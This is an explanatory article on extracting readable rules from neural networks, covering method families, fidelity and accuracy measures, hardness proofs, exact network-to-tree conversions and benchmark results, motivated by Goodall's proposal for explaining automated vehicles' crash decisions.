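# Extracting rules from neural networks: research progress and readiness for safety-critical use in automated vehicles

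## What rule extraction is and why it was proposed for automated vehicles

Rule extraction is a group of techniques for turning what a trained neural network has learned into if-then statements that a person can read. Computer scientists have worked on it since the late 1980s, mostly with small networks that classify records such as medical tests or loan applications. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall (2014) proposed using it for automated vehicles. Goodall argued that if a neural network helps determine how a vehicle behaves in a crash, a plain-language explanation of that behavior should be required, and suggested rule extraction as a starting point.

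Goodall started from the premise that even a vehicle with near-perfect sensors and software will sometimes crash, for instance when it is boxed in at a traffic light and a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. When every path leads to a collision, the software still has to choose one, using logic that programmers settled months or years earlier. Goodall saw two sources for that logic and trusted neither alone. Programmers can write rules, but some situations will always fall outside them, and even a formula that weighs the severity of each outcome by its probability needs somebody to set the severities. A neural network can instead learn from examples of human judgement, much as translation software improved once it learned from language itself rather than from experts' rules. However, nobody can then tell from the network why it chose one path over another.

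The proposal therefore has three phases. In Phase 1, which Goodall thought feasible with the technology of the day, developers, lawyers, transport engineers and ethicists agree on a public set of rules: injury is preferable to death, property damage is preferable to injury, and vulnerable road users take priority. The vehicle uses a numerical safety measure to break ties, and it brakes and takes evasive action where the rules conflict or do not cover the situation. Phase 2 adds a neural network. People score possible actions in simulated and recorded crashes as more or less ethical, without the time pressure of a real crash, and the network learns from the scores. It handles only situations that the written rules leave open, and it must stay within those rules. Goodall noted that the software for this phase did not yet exist. In Phase 3, a program extracts rules from the network and states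 them in natural language.

Phase 3 was proposed for two reasons. The first was that engineers cannot stop a crash from recurring if they do not know its cause. Investigators can use on-board recordings to reconstruct what the vehicle did, but even extensive testing gives them only a probabilistic understanding of why. The second was that a neural network could hide a manufacturer's bias. Manufacturers have a commercial motive to protect the people who buy their cars at the expense of everyone else. Such a preference would be obvious in a published rule, but in a network it could stay hidden until somebody analysed years of crash statistics.

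These reasons require rather different explanations. An engineer repairing a fault needs the grounds for one decision. An inspector looking for a hidden preference needs much more, because the explanation must cover the whole network, including its behaviour in situations that nobody has recorded yet.

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky had recommended decision trees, whose logic people can trace step by step, as a simpler alternative to opaque neural networks. Goodall considered decision trees another form of rule-writing and retained neural networks because they process large volumes of data accurately with little computation. Goodall had modest hopes for rule extraction because rules cannot accurately represent some of a network's decisions, some extracted rules are too complex to be useful, and the technique was "currently in the research phase".

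### From neurons to rules

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each by a fixed weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common activation function, ReLU, leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero. An older one, the sigmoid, squeezes any sum into the range between 0 and 1. In symbols, a neuron computes

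y = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the x's are its inputs, the w's its weights, b its bias and σ the activation function. Each layer of neurons feeds the next, the layers between input and output go by the name of hidden layers, and the last layer gives the output: a number, such as a steering angle, or a class, such as "brake". Training adjusts the weights and biases until the outputs come close to the right answers on a set of examples. Nothing in that process gives any single weight a meaning, so a printout of the weights explains very little.

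*Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) defines a rule as a statement of the form φ(x) ⇒ ψ(N(x)), meaning that if the input x meets the condition φ, the network's output N(x) meets the condition ψ. The rule describes the network rather than the road. It holds if it is true of every possible input. One counterexample disproves it, but proving that none exists can be very hard. A rule set is a group of rules meant to describe a whole network or task.

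Rule conditions come in several forms. An axis-parallel rule tests one input at a time against a threshold, as in "if the distance is under 20 metres and the closing speed is over 10 metres per second, then brake". An oblique rule tests a weighted sum of inputs. "Less than two seconds to impact" is oblique because it amounts to distance − 2 × closing speed < 0. Axis-parallel rules can only approximate that slanting boundary with many small steps. Other rules require at least m out of n conditions to hold, and fuzzy rules use terms such as "high" and "low" in place of numbers.

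A hypothetical network of three neurons is small enough to turn into rules by hand. It has three inputs, each 1 for yes and 0 for no: P (a pedestrian is ahead), F (the gap is closing fast) and L (the next lane is free). Each neuron outputs 1 if its sum is above zero and 0 otherwise.

- Neuron A computes 2P + 2F + L − 3.5.
- Neuron B computes 2P − 2L − 1.
- The output neuron computes A + B − 0.5, and an output of 1 means "brake hard".

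The procedure here is the "subset" search, which El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023), in *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, describe in a review of 89 papers. It goes neuron by neuron and looks for the smallest groups of inputs that push the sum above zero. For neuron A no single input is enough, since the best that one can do is 2 − 3.5 = −1.5. Among the pairs, P with F gives 0.5, while P with L and F with L both give −0.5. All three together give 1.5, but that group is redundant because P and F already suffice. So A is on exactly when a pedestrian is ahead and the gap is closing fast. For neuron B, P alone gives 1, but a free lane drags the sum down to −1, so B is on exactly when a pedestrian is ahead and the next lane is not free. The output neuron needs only one of the two, because 1 − 0.5 is already positive. Replacing A and B by their conditions leaves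 two rules:

- If a pedestrian is ahead and the gap is closing fast, the output is "brake hard".
- If a pedestrian is ahead and the next lane is not free, the output is "brake hard".

In every other case the output is "do not brake hard". The search was easy because three yes/no inputs allow only eight combinations. With n such inputs there are 2ⁿ combinations, which is more than a million when n = 20.

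A decision tree would express the same behaviour as a series of questions. Is a pedestrian ahead? If not, the vehicle does not brake hard. If so, is the gap closing fast? If it is, the vehicle brakes hard; if not, the answer depends on whether the next lane is free. Every path from the top question to an end point is a rule, and *CORTEX* (Kopanja, Savić and Longo, 2025) obtains its rule sets this way. Rules in a set can overlap, unlike paths in a tree. For example, a pedestrian ahead, a fast-closing gap and an occupied lane together satisfy both of the rules above. A tree's hierarchy also gives some idea of which inputs matter most, which a plain list of rules does not, but a rule is often easier to understand than a path through a tree.

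A heat map, by contrast, colours the inputs, or the pixels of an image, by how much each contributed to an output. Baba, Enbutu and Yoda proposed a forerunner in 1990, the causal index, which multiplies the weights along each path from an input to the output and adds up the products. In the three-neuron network the index is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4 for the pedestrian, 2 × 1 = 2 for the closing gap, and 1 × 1 − 2 × 1 = −1 for the free lane. These values rank the inputs sensibly, but nobody could work out from them that the network never brakes hard without a pedestrian, or that a free lane stops mattering once the gap is closing fast. El Mekkaoui and colleagues point out that most methods of this kind leave out the logical relation between the inputs they highlight. Most also explain one decision at a time, which could help Goodall's engineer but would not do much for the inspector.

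### Reading the neurons or querying the network

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle published the standard classification of rule extraction methods in 1995. *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks* (2011) lists the classification's five criteria. The one that has remained in common use is how much of the network's internal structure a method uses.

Decompositional methods find rules for each neuron and then merge them, as in the hand calculation. This requires every neuron to be either on or off, and to represent something meaningful by itself. The invented network was built to meet both conditions. Real networks produce graded values, so researchers round them off, or prune the network and train it with penalties that keep it simple. The second condition is harder to meet. El Mekkaoui and colleagues object that networks spread each concept over many neurons and use each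 neuron for many concepts. If so, a rule about one neuron may not correspond to anything a driver or an investigator would recognise. According to *NN2Rules* (2022), the existing decompositional methods also assumed a single hidden layer with sigmoid activations, which limited the networks they could be used on.

Pedagogical methods query the network from outside, without examining its neurons. Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik introduced the approach in 1994 by "viewing rule extraction as a learning task" (quoted in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, 2018). The task is to learn the function that the network computes. Their best-known algorithm, TREPAN, described in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, queries a network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. The tree is a surrogate, a readable model that imitates the network. For the three-neuron example,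 a program could try all eight inputs and recover the two rules exactly.

When inputs are continuous, no program can test them all, so the surrogate is a guess at how the network behaves between the tested points. However, the approach works on any network design and runs faster than decompositional methods, as *Rule Extraction Algorithm for Deep Neural Networks* (2016) notes. El Mekkaoui and colleagues consider this family of methods the most suitable for deep networks, but warn that a surrogate approximates the network and may explain it wrongly.

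Eclectic methods combine the two approaches. They look inside the network, usually to find out which inputs matter, and then write rules that map inputs directly to outputs. This greatly reduces the search but can miss rules. Suppose such a method computed the causal index above, discarded L as the weakest input, fixed the lane as "free", and queried the network on the remaining four combinations. It would find the rule about the fast-closing gap but miss the rule about the occupied lane.

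### How researchers score a rule set

That incomplete result, "brake hard if a pedestrian is ahead and the gap is closing fast, otherwise do not", makes a handy test case for the usual yardsticks. Fidelity is the share of tested inputs on which the rule set gives the same output as the network. Accuracy is the share on which it gives the correct output. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, writes them as

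fidelity = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ f_N(x)] and accuracy = 1 − Prob[f_R(x) ≠ h(x)],

where f_R is the function that the rules compute, f_N the one that the network computes, and h the one that somebody wanted. The incomplete rule set differs from the network on one input in eight, a pedestrian ahead with the gap not closing fast and the next lane occupied, so its fidelity over all eight is 87.5%.

Suppose that the designers never wanted hard braking in that case, and that the network has learned a fault. The incomplete rule set then has an accuracy of 100%, while the complete one, despite its perfect fidelity, has an accuracy of only 87.5%. Zhou called this the fidelity-accuracy dilemma and attributed it to confusing two aims. Someone who wants a good, readable classifier should judge the rules by accuracy and ignore fidelity. Someone who wants to understand a particular network should do the reverse,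 and should even be wary of rules that are more accurate than the network. Goodall's crash investigator has the second aim, since a rule set that corrects the network's mistake would leave the cause of the crash out of the explanation.

Fidelity is an average over the inputs the testers chose, so a rule can score high and still differ from the network in rare but important driving situations. If a pedestrian is ahead in one of every thousand moments of recorded driving, the rule "never brake hard" matches the three-neuron network at least 99.9% of the time.

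Coverage, which many papers call completeness, is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. The two braking rules cover three of the eight inputs. Adding "in every other case, do not brake hard" raises coverage to 100%, but a catch-all rule like this does not explain the decision. An investigator asking why a car did not brake hard would learn only that no braking rule applied.

Consistency, in Zhou's sense, means that rules extracted after separate training runs classify the test cases in the same way. This would presumably matter to a manufacturer that retrains its network for every software update. Wurm instead uses the word to mean that the rules in a set do not contradict each other. Size is the number of rules and the number of conditions in each. Researchers use it as a stand-in for comprehensibility because it is easy to count, but the count alone cannot show whether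 anyone understands the rules.

The measures used to evaluate rule extraction have changed little. *From Abductive Explanations to Global Logical Rules for Node Classification in SGCs* (2026) reports fidelity, coverage, number of rules and rule length for a method that explains neural networks that work on graphs (items joined by links). On Cora, a standard collection of scientific papers linked by citations, the method reached a fidelity of 90.7% with 77 rules, while a competing method reached 78.6% with 318 rules. A smaller rule set can therefore be more faithful. More commonly, short rule sets are less faithful, as Kopanja and colleagues found across six methods and eight datasets.

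### The research Goodall could draw on

The field began in 1988, when Stephen Gallant used a simple network as the knowledge base of an expert system and added a routine that extracted rules to explain its conclusions. In 1991 Towell and Shavlik, in *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, extracted rules that experts could read from networks initialized with rule-based knowledge of their subject. In 1995 Thrun tested a method called validity interval analysis on a robot arm. The method propagates a rule's conditions through the network as ranges of values to check whether the rule is compatible with what the network computes. Many more papers followed in the 1990s, but interest then declined, possibly because interest in neural networks did.

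Goodall cited two works on extraction. For the general idea he relied on *The truth will come to light* (Tickle, Andrews and colleagues, 1998), a survey that extended the 1995 classification to more types of network, including recurrent ones, which feed their earlier results back in as inputs. The survey covered open problems as much as successes. Tickle and colleagues asked for a consistent theory to replace what had until recently been "a disparate collection of empirical results".

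The evidence of "promise" was a 2012 paper by M. Gethsiyal Augasta and T. Kathirvalavakumar on a pedagogical method named RxREN. *Novel algorithms for Knowledge discovery from neural networks in Classification problems* (Augasta, 2013) describes its two stages. The algorithm first removes inputs from the trained network and looks at the cases that the network then misclassifies. It permanently drops inputs whose removal does little harm, and for each remaining input it works out the range of values that a case must have to belong to a given class. It then combines the ranges into rules, drops conditions that do not help, and adjusts the rest using the cases that the rules still get wrong. The six datasets, none of which involved driving, held between 150 and 1,000 examples each on subjects such as iris flowers, hepatitis and credit.

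RxREN's main claimed advantage was high accuracy from a small number of rules. Kopanja and colleagues later ran it on eight datasets, and the rule sets were small, averaging from about two to about eight rules. However, their fidelity ranged from 11% to 63%. On a credit dataset with two classes, two rules matched the network on 33% of cases, while random guessing would match about half. The set-up may partly explain the poor fidelity, because these networks had two hidden layers and *NN2Rules* describes RxREN as a method for networks with one. But the six methods ranked much the same on single-layer networks. The retest also scored the rules on the same data used to build them, which should have inflated the figures.

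## Proofs about extracted rules

A proof can show that a rule always holds, which even perfect fidelity on the tested inputs cannot. Wurm studied how hard such proofs are to find and knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, although Thrun's validity interval analysis was arguably one. Wurm asked whether a given rule holds for a given network, whether a rule set is consistent (at least one network could obey all its rules), and whether it is exhaustive (it allows at most one output for every input).

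The answers cover four types of rule. Axis-parallel rules are a special case of oblique rules, which are a special case of m-of-n rules. The fourth type, the monotonicity rule, gives fuzzy rules an exact meaning. The fuzzy rule "If the closing speed is high and the distance is small, the braking force is high" is neither true nor false until somebody defines "high" and "small". Wurm therefore reads it as a comparison, meaning that if the closing speed rises and the distance shrinks, the braking force does not fall.

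### Why checking a rule is hard

For ReLU networks, checking whether a rule holds is co-NP-complete for all four types of rule. A yes/no problem is in co-NP if every "no" has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem. The obvious proof that a rule fails is a counterexample. Wurm's version lists which neurons are on and which conditions the counterexample meets, because a computer can then find the input by solving a set of linear inequalities. A "yes" has no such obvious short proof, since the proof would have to exclude counterexamples everywhere. "Complete" means that the problem is at least as hard as any other in co-NP. A procedure that checked every rule quickly would therefore make it possible to solve all those other problems quickly, and computer scientists generally assume that no such procedure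 exists.

To prove this, Wurm turned a well-known logic puzzle, 3SAT, into a network. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses that must all be true at once. Each clause joins three statements with "or", and each statement is a variable or its negation. The puzzle is to find out whether any choice of true and false for the variables satisfies the whole formula. A small example is

(A or B or not C) and (not A or not B or C).

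The network for this formula works as follows:

1. It has one input per variable, a, b and c. A value of 1 stands for true and 0 for false, but the inputs can also take any value in between.
2. Each variable gets two neurons. For A they compute f(2a − 1), which stands for "A", and f(1 − 2a), which stands for "not A". The function f leaves numbers between 0 and 1 alone, raises negative numbers to 0 and cuts larger ones down to 1. A few ReLU neurons are enough to compute it. If a = 1 the two values are 1 and 0, if a = 0.8 they are 0.6 and 0, and if a = 0.5 both are 0. They are never both positive.
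3. Each clause gets a neuron that adds up the values of its three statements and applies f.
4. The output neuron adds up the clause values, subtracts one less than the number of clauses, and applies ReLU. With two clauses it computes ReLU(c₁ + c₂ − 1), which reaches 1 only if both clause values are 1.

If a = 1 and b = c = 0, the first clause adds up to 2, which f cuts to 1, and the second adds up to 1. The output is 1, which matches the formula, since it is true when A is true and B and C are false. If a = b = 1 and c = 0, the second clause adds up to 0 and the output is 0.

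Suppose the rule to be checked is "if every input lies between 0 and 1, the output stays below 1". Any choice that satisfies the formula breaks this rule. Conversely, if some input raises the output to 1, every clause must contain at least one statement with a positive value, and rounding the inputs to 0 or 1 gives a choice that satisfies the formula. The rule therefore holds exactly when the formula cannot be satisfied, so a fast way to check such rules would also solve 3SAT quickly. Approximating the maximum output is no easier, because the output is 0 for every input when no choice satisfies the formula, and so even telling a maximum of 0 from a maximum of 1 is as hard as 3SAT.

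Consistency and exhaustiveness are at least as hard to check for axis-parallel, oblique and m-of-n rules. Rules can conflict even if they never apply to the same input. For example, no ReLU network can satisfy both "if the distance is at most 20 metres, brake at full force" and "if the distance is over 20 metres, do not brake", because its output is a continuous function of its input. Wurm showed that if there are gaps between the rules' conditions, some ReLU network can satisfy all the rules, provided that each rule permits some output. Monotonicity rules are easier to check. A set of them is always consistent and never exhaustive, because a network that always gives the same output satisfies all of them.

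These worst-case results show that some combinations of network and rule are hard to check, not that most are, and engineers have used solvers to prove rules about networks of practical use. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, showed that the hard cases do not all depend on finely tuned weights that training would never produce, because rule checking can stay hard when the weights contain a little random noise. By contrast, the simplex method, a standard optimization algorithm, can be very slow on contrived problems but becomes fast once the numbers contain a little random noise. The proof uses another network built from 3SAT, with a single hidden layer. Random noise of about 0.0005 on every weight leaves the right answer unchanged with a probability above 99.9%, so a method that was fast on noisy networks would also solve the original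 3SAT problem quickly. But somebody still has to design the underlying network to be hard, and Soltanalian makes no claim about typical trained networks.

The number of inputs probably matters more in practice. According to *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025), the running time of brute-force enumeration scales with the number of inputs essentially as well as any method's can, even for networks with one hidden layer and few, small weights. The paper leaves open whether special network designs, or training that guarantees easy checking, could avoid this limit.

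### Can a rule set replace the network?

Wurm's Theorem 4 shows that if a finite, consistent set of axis-parallel, oblique and m-of-n rules allows a ReLU network only one output for each input, the network must be constant, meaning that it gives the same output for every input. Such rules therefore cannot completely determine a network that would be useful in a car.

For example, suppose a network's braking force falls steadily from 100% at a distance of zero to nothing at 50 metres. A correct rule is "if the distance is between 20 and 30 metres, the force is between 40% and 60%". Someone could alter the network so that at 25 metres it brakes with the force it used to apply at 27, and shift the neighbouring values to fit. The altered network is different but still obeys the rule. Narrower rules leave less room for such changes, but a finite number of rules always leaves some stretch of distances,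 however short, over which the same conditions hold throughout. Wurm proves that a ReLU network can always produce such a shift within that stretch, and that the same argument works for any number of inputs.

The theorem limits rule extraction less than it seems to, because it rules out only exact descriptions. A hundred rules, each covering half a metre, would give the braking force to within one percentage point. The theorem also depends on Wurm's definition of a rule, in which the conclusion can contain only the output. If the conclusion could also contain the input, a single rule would describe the whole slope exactly: "if the distance is under 50 metres, the force is 100% minus 2% for every metre".

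The theorem applies to outputs that vary continuously, such as a steering angle or a braking force. A network that instead picks one of a few actions usually computes a score for each and takes the highest. The input space then divides into finitely many regions with flat boundaries, each with one winning action, and a finite set of oblique rules can describe them all. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) proved in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers* that every ReLU network of this type has an exactly equivalent decision tree. Goodall's network could have such an equivalent if it chose from a short, fixed list of crash manoeuvres. Checking a proposed rule would be no easier, though, since Wurm's hardness result also covers networks that pick the highest score.

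### Rewriting a network as a tree

The equivalent tree is possible because a ReLU neuron is either off (it outputs zero) or on (it outputs its weighted sum). For any fixed set of neurons that are on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so it reduces to one linear formula.

Take a hypothetical network that computes a braking force in per cent from the distance d in metres and the closing speed v in metres per second. It has two hidden neurons, A = ReLU(2v − d) and B = ReLU(v − 20), and its output is 2A + B. There are four cases:

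| Neuron A (2v − d > 0) | Neuron B (v − 20 > 0) | Braking force |
|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 |
| on | off | 4v − 2d |
| off | on | v − 20 |
| on | on | 5v − 2d − 20 |

The table is a decision tree with two questions and four end points. It is exact for every distance and speed because its conclusions are formulas. Deeper networks can also be written as decision trees. A second-layer neuron takes its inputs from the first layer, but by the time a path in the tree reaches that neuron, the states of the first-layer neurons are known, so its sum is again a weighted sum of the original inputs. Every question in the tree is therefore an oblique test. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that such a tree exists for every feedforward ReLU network (one without loops) and identifies the difficulty as finding and storing all the cases.

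Every hidden neuron can double the number of cases. *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (Monke, Fresz and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network with hidden layers of two and three neurons. The first neuron splits the tree into 2 branches, the second into 4, and the three in the next layer into 8, 16 and 32. A network with 300 hidden neurons would give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ branches, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The same doubling lets networks store decisions very compactly. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) points out that M neurons are enough to represent an oblique tree with 2ᴹ end points.

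Many of these branches are impossible because no input meets all the conditions along them. With two inputs, each neuron in a single hidden layer corresponds to a straight line across a plane, and 300 lines divide a plane into at most 45,151 regions. With four inputs, the limit is about 335 million. Chang and colleagues check each branch before creating it and keep only the possible ones, so for a fixed number of inputs and layers, the size of their trees grows as a power of the layer width instead of exponentially. They converted networks for two standard simulated tasks, driving an underpowered car up a hill (two inputs) and balancing a pole on a cart (four inputs), each in under a minute. Extending this to dozens of sensor readings would be much harder, and even more so for the pixels of a camera image.

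Monke and colleagues save more memory by building only the branches that their training and test data reach. They estimate that a network with 10,000 hidden neurons would need between 31 and 630 gigabytes, compared with at least 2 × 10²³ gigabytes for an older algorithm. But the tree is exact only for the data used to build it. A new input can activate a combination of neurons that did not occur in that data, and the tree has no branch for it. This is a serious gap for Goodall's inspector because crashes are rare and often unusual.

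An engineer investigating one crash does not need the whole tree. Running the network on the recorded input shows which neurons were on, and these determine one path through the tree, with one exact formula at the end. But the path is hard to read, because with 300 hidden neurons it can have 300 conditions, each on a weighted sum of all the inputs. Monke and colleagues consider their trees too complex to understand and reduce them to importance scores for each input. These scores follow exactly from the network's weights, unlike those of popular approximate methods, but like heat maps, they don't show how the inputs are logically related.

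### Networks built to be read

An alternative is to design the network so that each neuron already is a rule. In classical logic this is awkward, since a neuron's output is usually a graded value and not simply true or false. Łukasiewicz logic, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, allows any degree of truth between 0 and 1:

- "not x" is 1 − x,
- "x and y" is max(0, x + y − 1),
- "x or y" is min(1, x + y).

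A neuron can compute the logical operations "and", "or" and "not". Suppose a neuron has two inputs, x and y, each with a weight of 1, and its output is limited to the range from 0 to 1. With a bias of −1 it computes exactly "x and y", and with a bias of 0 exactly "x or y". Changing an input's weight to −1 and adjusting the bias to match negates that input. If every neuron in a network has this form, the formula can be read directly from the network, and the two are equivalent.

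The formula can still be hard to check. Wurm's 3SAT network uses the same cut-off function, and its clause neurons are Łukasiewicz "or"s. Its formula is easy to read, but finding out whether the output can ever reach 1 is as hard as it was for the network.

The practical problem is that training normally produces fractional weights. Leandro (2026), in *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended*, compared three ways of forcing the weights to whole numbers, using six small public datasets with 17 to 111 inputs and ten training runs on each. One method reached whole numbers in all ten runs on one dataset and in none on another. The other two always reached them, but their networks tended to contain neurons that matched no single connective, so the formula was only an approximation. Accuracy was also poor, averaging only between 60% and 71% even with the best method for each dataset.

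Leandro counts only one formula as fully exact. It came from MONK-3, an artificial puzzle about classifying robots, and reads "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for a yes/no feature. It was right on 97.2% of test cases. A formula for diagnosing heart disease used 5 of 22 inputs and was right for 85% of 61 patients. This result looks atypical, because the same training method scored 60% in each of the ten benchmark runs.

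*Neural Network-Based Rule Models With Truth Tables* (Benamira, Guérand et al., 2023) derives Truth Table rules from a network built of small filters, each of which takes at most nine yes/no inputs and gives a yes/no output. The number of input combinations doubles with each added input, but the limit of nine lets a program try them all (at most 2⁹ = 512) and write down a filter's complete truth table, whatever happens inside the filter. A standard algorithm then turns the table into the shortest equivalent formula. The network's last layer adds up the filters' outputs as weighted or unweighted votes. Continuous inputs such as age are converted to yes/no values using thresholds that the network learns, so the resulting rules are axis-parallel.

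Benamira and colleagues tested the method on seven datasets, none of them about driving. On a census dataset, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, a large version reached 85.1% accuracy with 288 rules and a small one 84.2% with 130. Two genetic datasets had more than 20,000 inputs each, and the method produced 1,064 rules for one and 9,472 for the other. On the second, its accuracy of 83.5% was barely above the 83.3% of a simple linear model. A rule learner that uses no neural network matched the census result with only 16 rules, although it could not handle the genetic data. Exact rules can thus be extracted at a fairly large scale, but 9,472 rules are too many for a person to read, especially when the outcome depends on the combined votes of all of them.

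The word "exact" also needs qualification. The truth tables match the network perfectly, but a later step removes filters whose tables nearly coincide. On the census data, this step and a harmless simplification together lowered accuracy from 84.6% to 84.2%, so the shortened rule set is no longer quite the same function. *From MLPs to Logic*, by Alsowail, Ho and Mackie, uses the word even more loosely. It describes an "exact translation" of a trained network into logic, but the program first trains a surrogate tree, and only the step from the tree to the rules is exact, as the paper later explains. On breast cancer data, the network was right in 94% of test cases and the 14 rules in 89%, so the rules cannot be equivalent to the network.

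### Guaranteed reasons for one decision

Some researchers prove a rule about one decision at a time instead of describing the whole network. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of input values that guarantees the output, whatever values the other inputs take within their permitted ranges. As *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) points out, these values form a rule. The usual procedure starts with all the input values and tests them one by one, dropping a value if a solver proves that the output stays the same without it and keeping the value if the solver finds a counterexample.

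Suppose the three-neuron network brakes hard for a pedestrian ahead while the gap is closing fast and the next lane is occupied. The procedure could drop the lane first, because a pedestrian and a fast-closing gap are enough to cause braking. It must then keep both, so the explanation is "a pedestrian is ahead and the gap is closing fast". If it dropped the gap first, the explanation would be "a pedestrian is ahead and the next lane is not free". Both are correct, so an investigator who sees only one has a sufficient reason for the braking but not the only one. Either the gap or the lane can be dropped, but the network might not brake if both are, so a program cannot test each input separately and then drop all those that seem irrelevant.

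Both explanations in the example have two values, but one minimal explanation can be longer than another, because "minimal" means only that no value can be dropped. The shortest is called the minimum explanation, and finding it takes more work.

Finding even a minimal explanation takes a lot of computation. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that each check is NP-complete (when framed as a search for a counterexample; proving that there is none is the complementary problem) and that the number of checks grows in proportion to the number of inputs, so an image can require a hard check for every pixel. To reduce this work, the paper merges neurons that behave alike, which gives a smaller network whose output is a range of values. An explanation that is valid for this whole range is also valid for the original network, whereas a guarantee about a surrogate need not carry over.

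A team from Airbus, the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem replaced most of the exact checks with ones that need less computation. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes upper and lower bounds on how much each pixel could change the result. The bounds account for the pixels' combined effect, so the method can drop many pixels at once. If the bounds are too loose, the explanation keeps pixels it does not need, but the guarantee still holds. The team used this method to produce the first such explanations for a ResNet, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. Exact methods could not handle that network.

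A vehicle's camera typically records over a million pixels, not a thousand. The guarantees for images also usually cover only small changes to each pixel. Boumazouza and colleagues mention that in more complex photographs, only changes to a few pixels may be provably safe, even if the network was trained to be robust. An explanation would then have to include nearly all the other pixels, making it useless to an investigator. Even when the proofs succeed, the results can be hard to read, and *Interpreting Logical Explanations of Classifying Neural Networks* (Leopardi, Labbaf and colleagues, 2026) proposes geometric methods to help people understand them. The technique suits Goodall's engineer best when the network has few inputs and each is meaningful on its own, such as a distance or a speed.

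## Benchmark tests on small classifiers

When a network is too large for proofs, researchers usually measure fidelity on test inputs. Most of these tests use small classifiers, which are networks that sort records into a few classes. Some papers mention failures of self-driving cars as a reason for the work, but none of their datasets involves driving. The conditions are also easier than in a vehicle. Most inputs are numbers in a table rather than camera images, and each decision has no effect on later inputs, whereas a driving decision changes the situation that follows.

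### DeepRED and ECLAIRE

El Mekkaoui and colleagues trace one line of decompositional methods back to CRED, a 2001 algorithm for networks with one hidden layer. CRED grows a decision tree that predicts the network's output from the values of its hidden neurons. For example, this tree might contain the rule "if neuron 2 is above 0.5 and neuron 1 is at most 0.6, the class is A". For each of the two conditions, CRED grows another tree that predicts from the network's inputs whether the condition holds. It then replaces the conditions with the rules from these trees, so the final rules contain only inputs.

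In 2016, *DeepRED*, by Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, extended this procedure to any number of hidden layers. DeepRED works backwards from the output, describing each layer in terms of the one before it, and then merges the descriptions. Zilke and colleagues knew of no earlier algorithm explicitly tested on networks with several hidden layers. Their test networks were small. The largest had hidden layers of 40 and 30 neurons, and the deepest, which they built by hand, had five hidden layers with 20 neurons in total.

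Merging becomes a problem in larger networks because it multiplies the number of rules at each layer. If a rule has three conditions, and expressing each one in terms of the previous layer takes ten rules, merging produces one rule for every combination, or 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 rules.

Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, avoided this explosion with an algorithm called ECLAIRE, which newer methods still use as a baseline. It works as follows:

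1. Run the network on the training samples and record its answers and the values of all its hidden neurons.
2. For each hidden layer separately, grow a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from that layer's values, and turn the tree into rules.
3. Take the whole "if" part of each rule, with all its conditions together, and note for which samples it holds. Grow a second tree that predicts this from the network's inputs.
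4. Replace the "if" part with the rules from the second tree, keep the original conclusion, and pool the rules from all the layers.

If several rules apply to an input, a vote among them decides its class, and if none applies, the input gets a default class. The three-condition rule from the example now needs one second-stage tree instead of three, so the numbers of rules are added rather than multiplied. With the tree algorithm the team used, ECLAIRE's running time grows at most with the cube of the number of samples, whereas DeepRED's grows exponentially. However, ECLAIRE provides no guarantees for inputs outside the training samples, because both sets of trees are only approximations.

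Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a slightly improved version of DeepRED and with the simplest pedagogical method, a single decision tree trained on the network's outputs. The table gives the average fidelity and average number of rules over five rounds of testing, each on a different fifth of the data.

| Dataset | Neurons in each hidden layer | ECLAIRE | Single tree | DeepRED |
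|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 64, 32, 16 | 91.4%, 87 rules | 53.0%, 1 rule | 88.1%, 9,150 rules |
| Breast cancer, ER status | 128, 16 | 94.7%, 48 rules | 93.0%, 22 rules | 92.3%, 4,141 rules |
| Breast cancer, tumour type | 128, 16 | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.3%, 13 rules | 89.3%, 599 rules |
| MAGIC (telescope data) | 64, 32, 16 | 87.4%, 396 rules | 85.4%, 58 rules | 81.0%, 5,143 rules |
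| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 128, 64, 32, 16, 8 | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules | 86.4%, 263 rules |
| Letter recognition | 128, 64 | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules | 4.1%, 16,203 rules |

The XOR task shows why the hidden layers can help. Each sample has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the correct label is "yes" if exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. Neither of these inputs predicts the label without the other, so a tree that tests one input at a time has no useful first split. The single tree always returned the same class. The network's hidden layers had already combined the two inputs, and ECLAIRE could use the result.

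ECLAIRE's results were less impressive on the other datasets. It was at least as faithful as DeepRED on all of them, but on the medical and physics data it beat the single tree by at most two percentage points and needed about two to ten times as many rules. On letter recognition, which has 26 classes, it did worse than the single tree. The tree algorithm caused much of that poor result. When the team switched from C5.0 to the older CART, the single tree's fidelity on letters rose from 60.3% to 85.2%. All the figures are probably somewhat too high, because the team tried several settings for each method and reported the rule set that did best on the test data.

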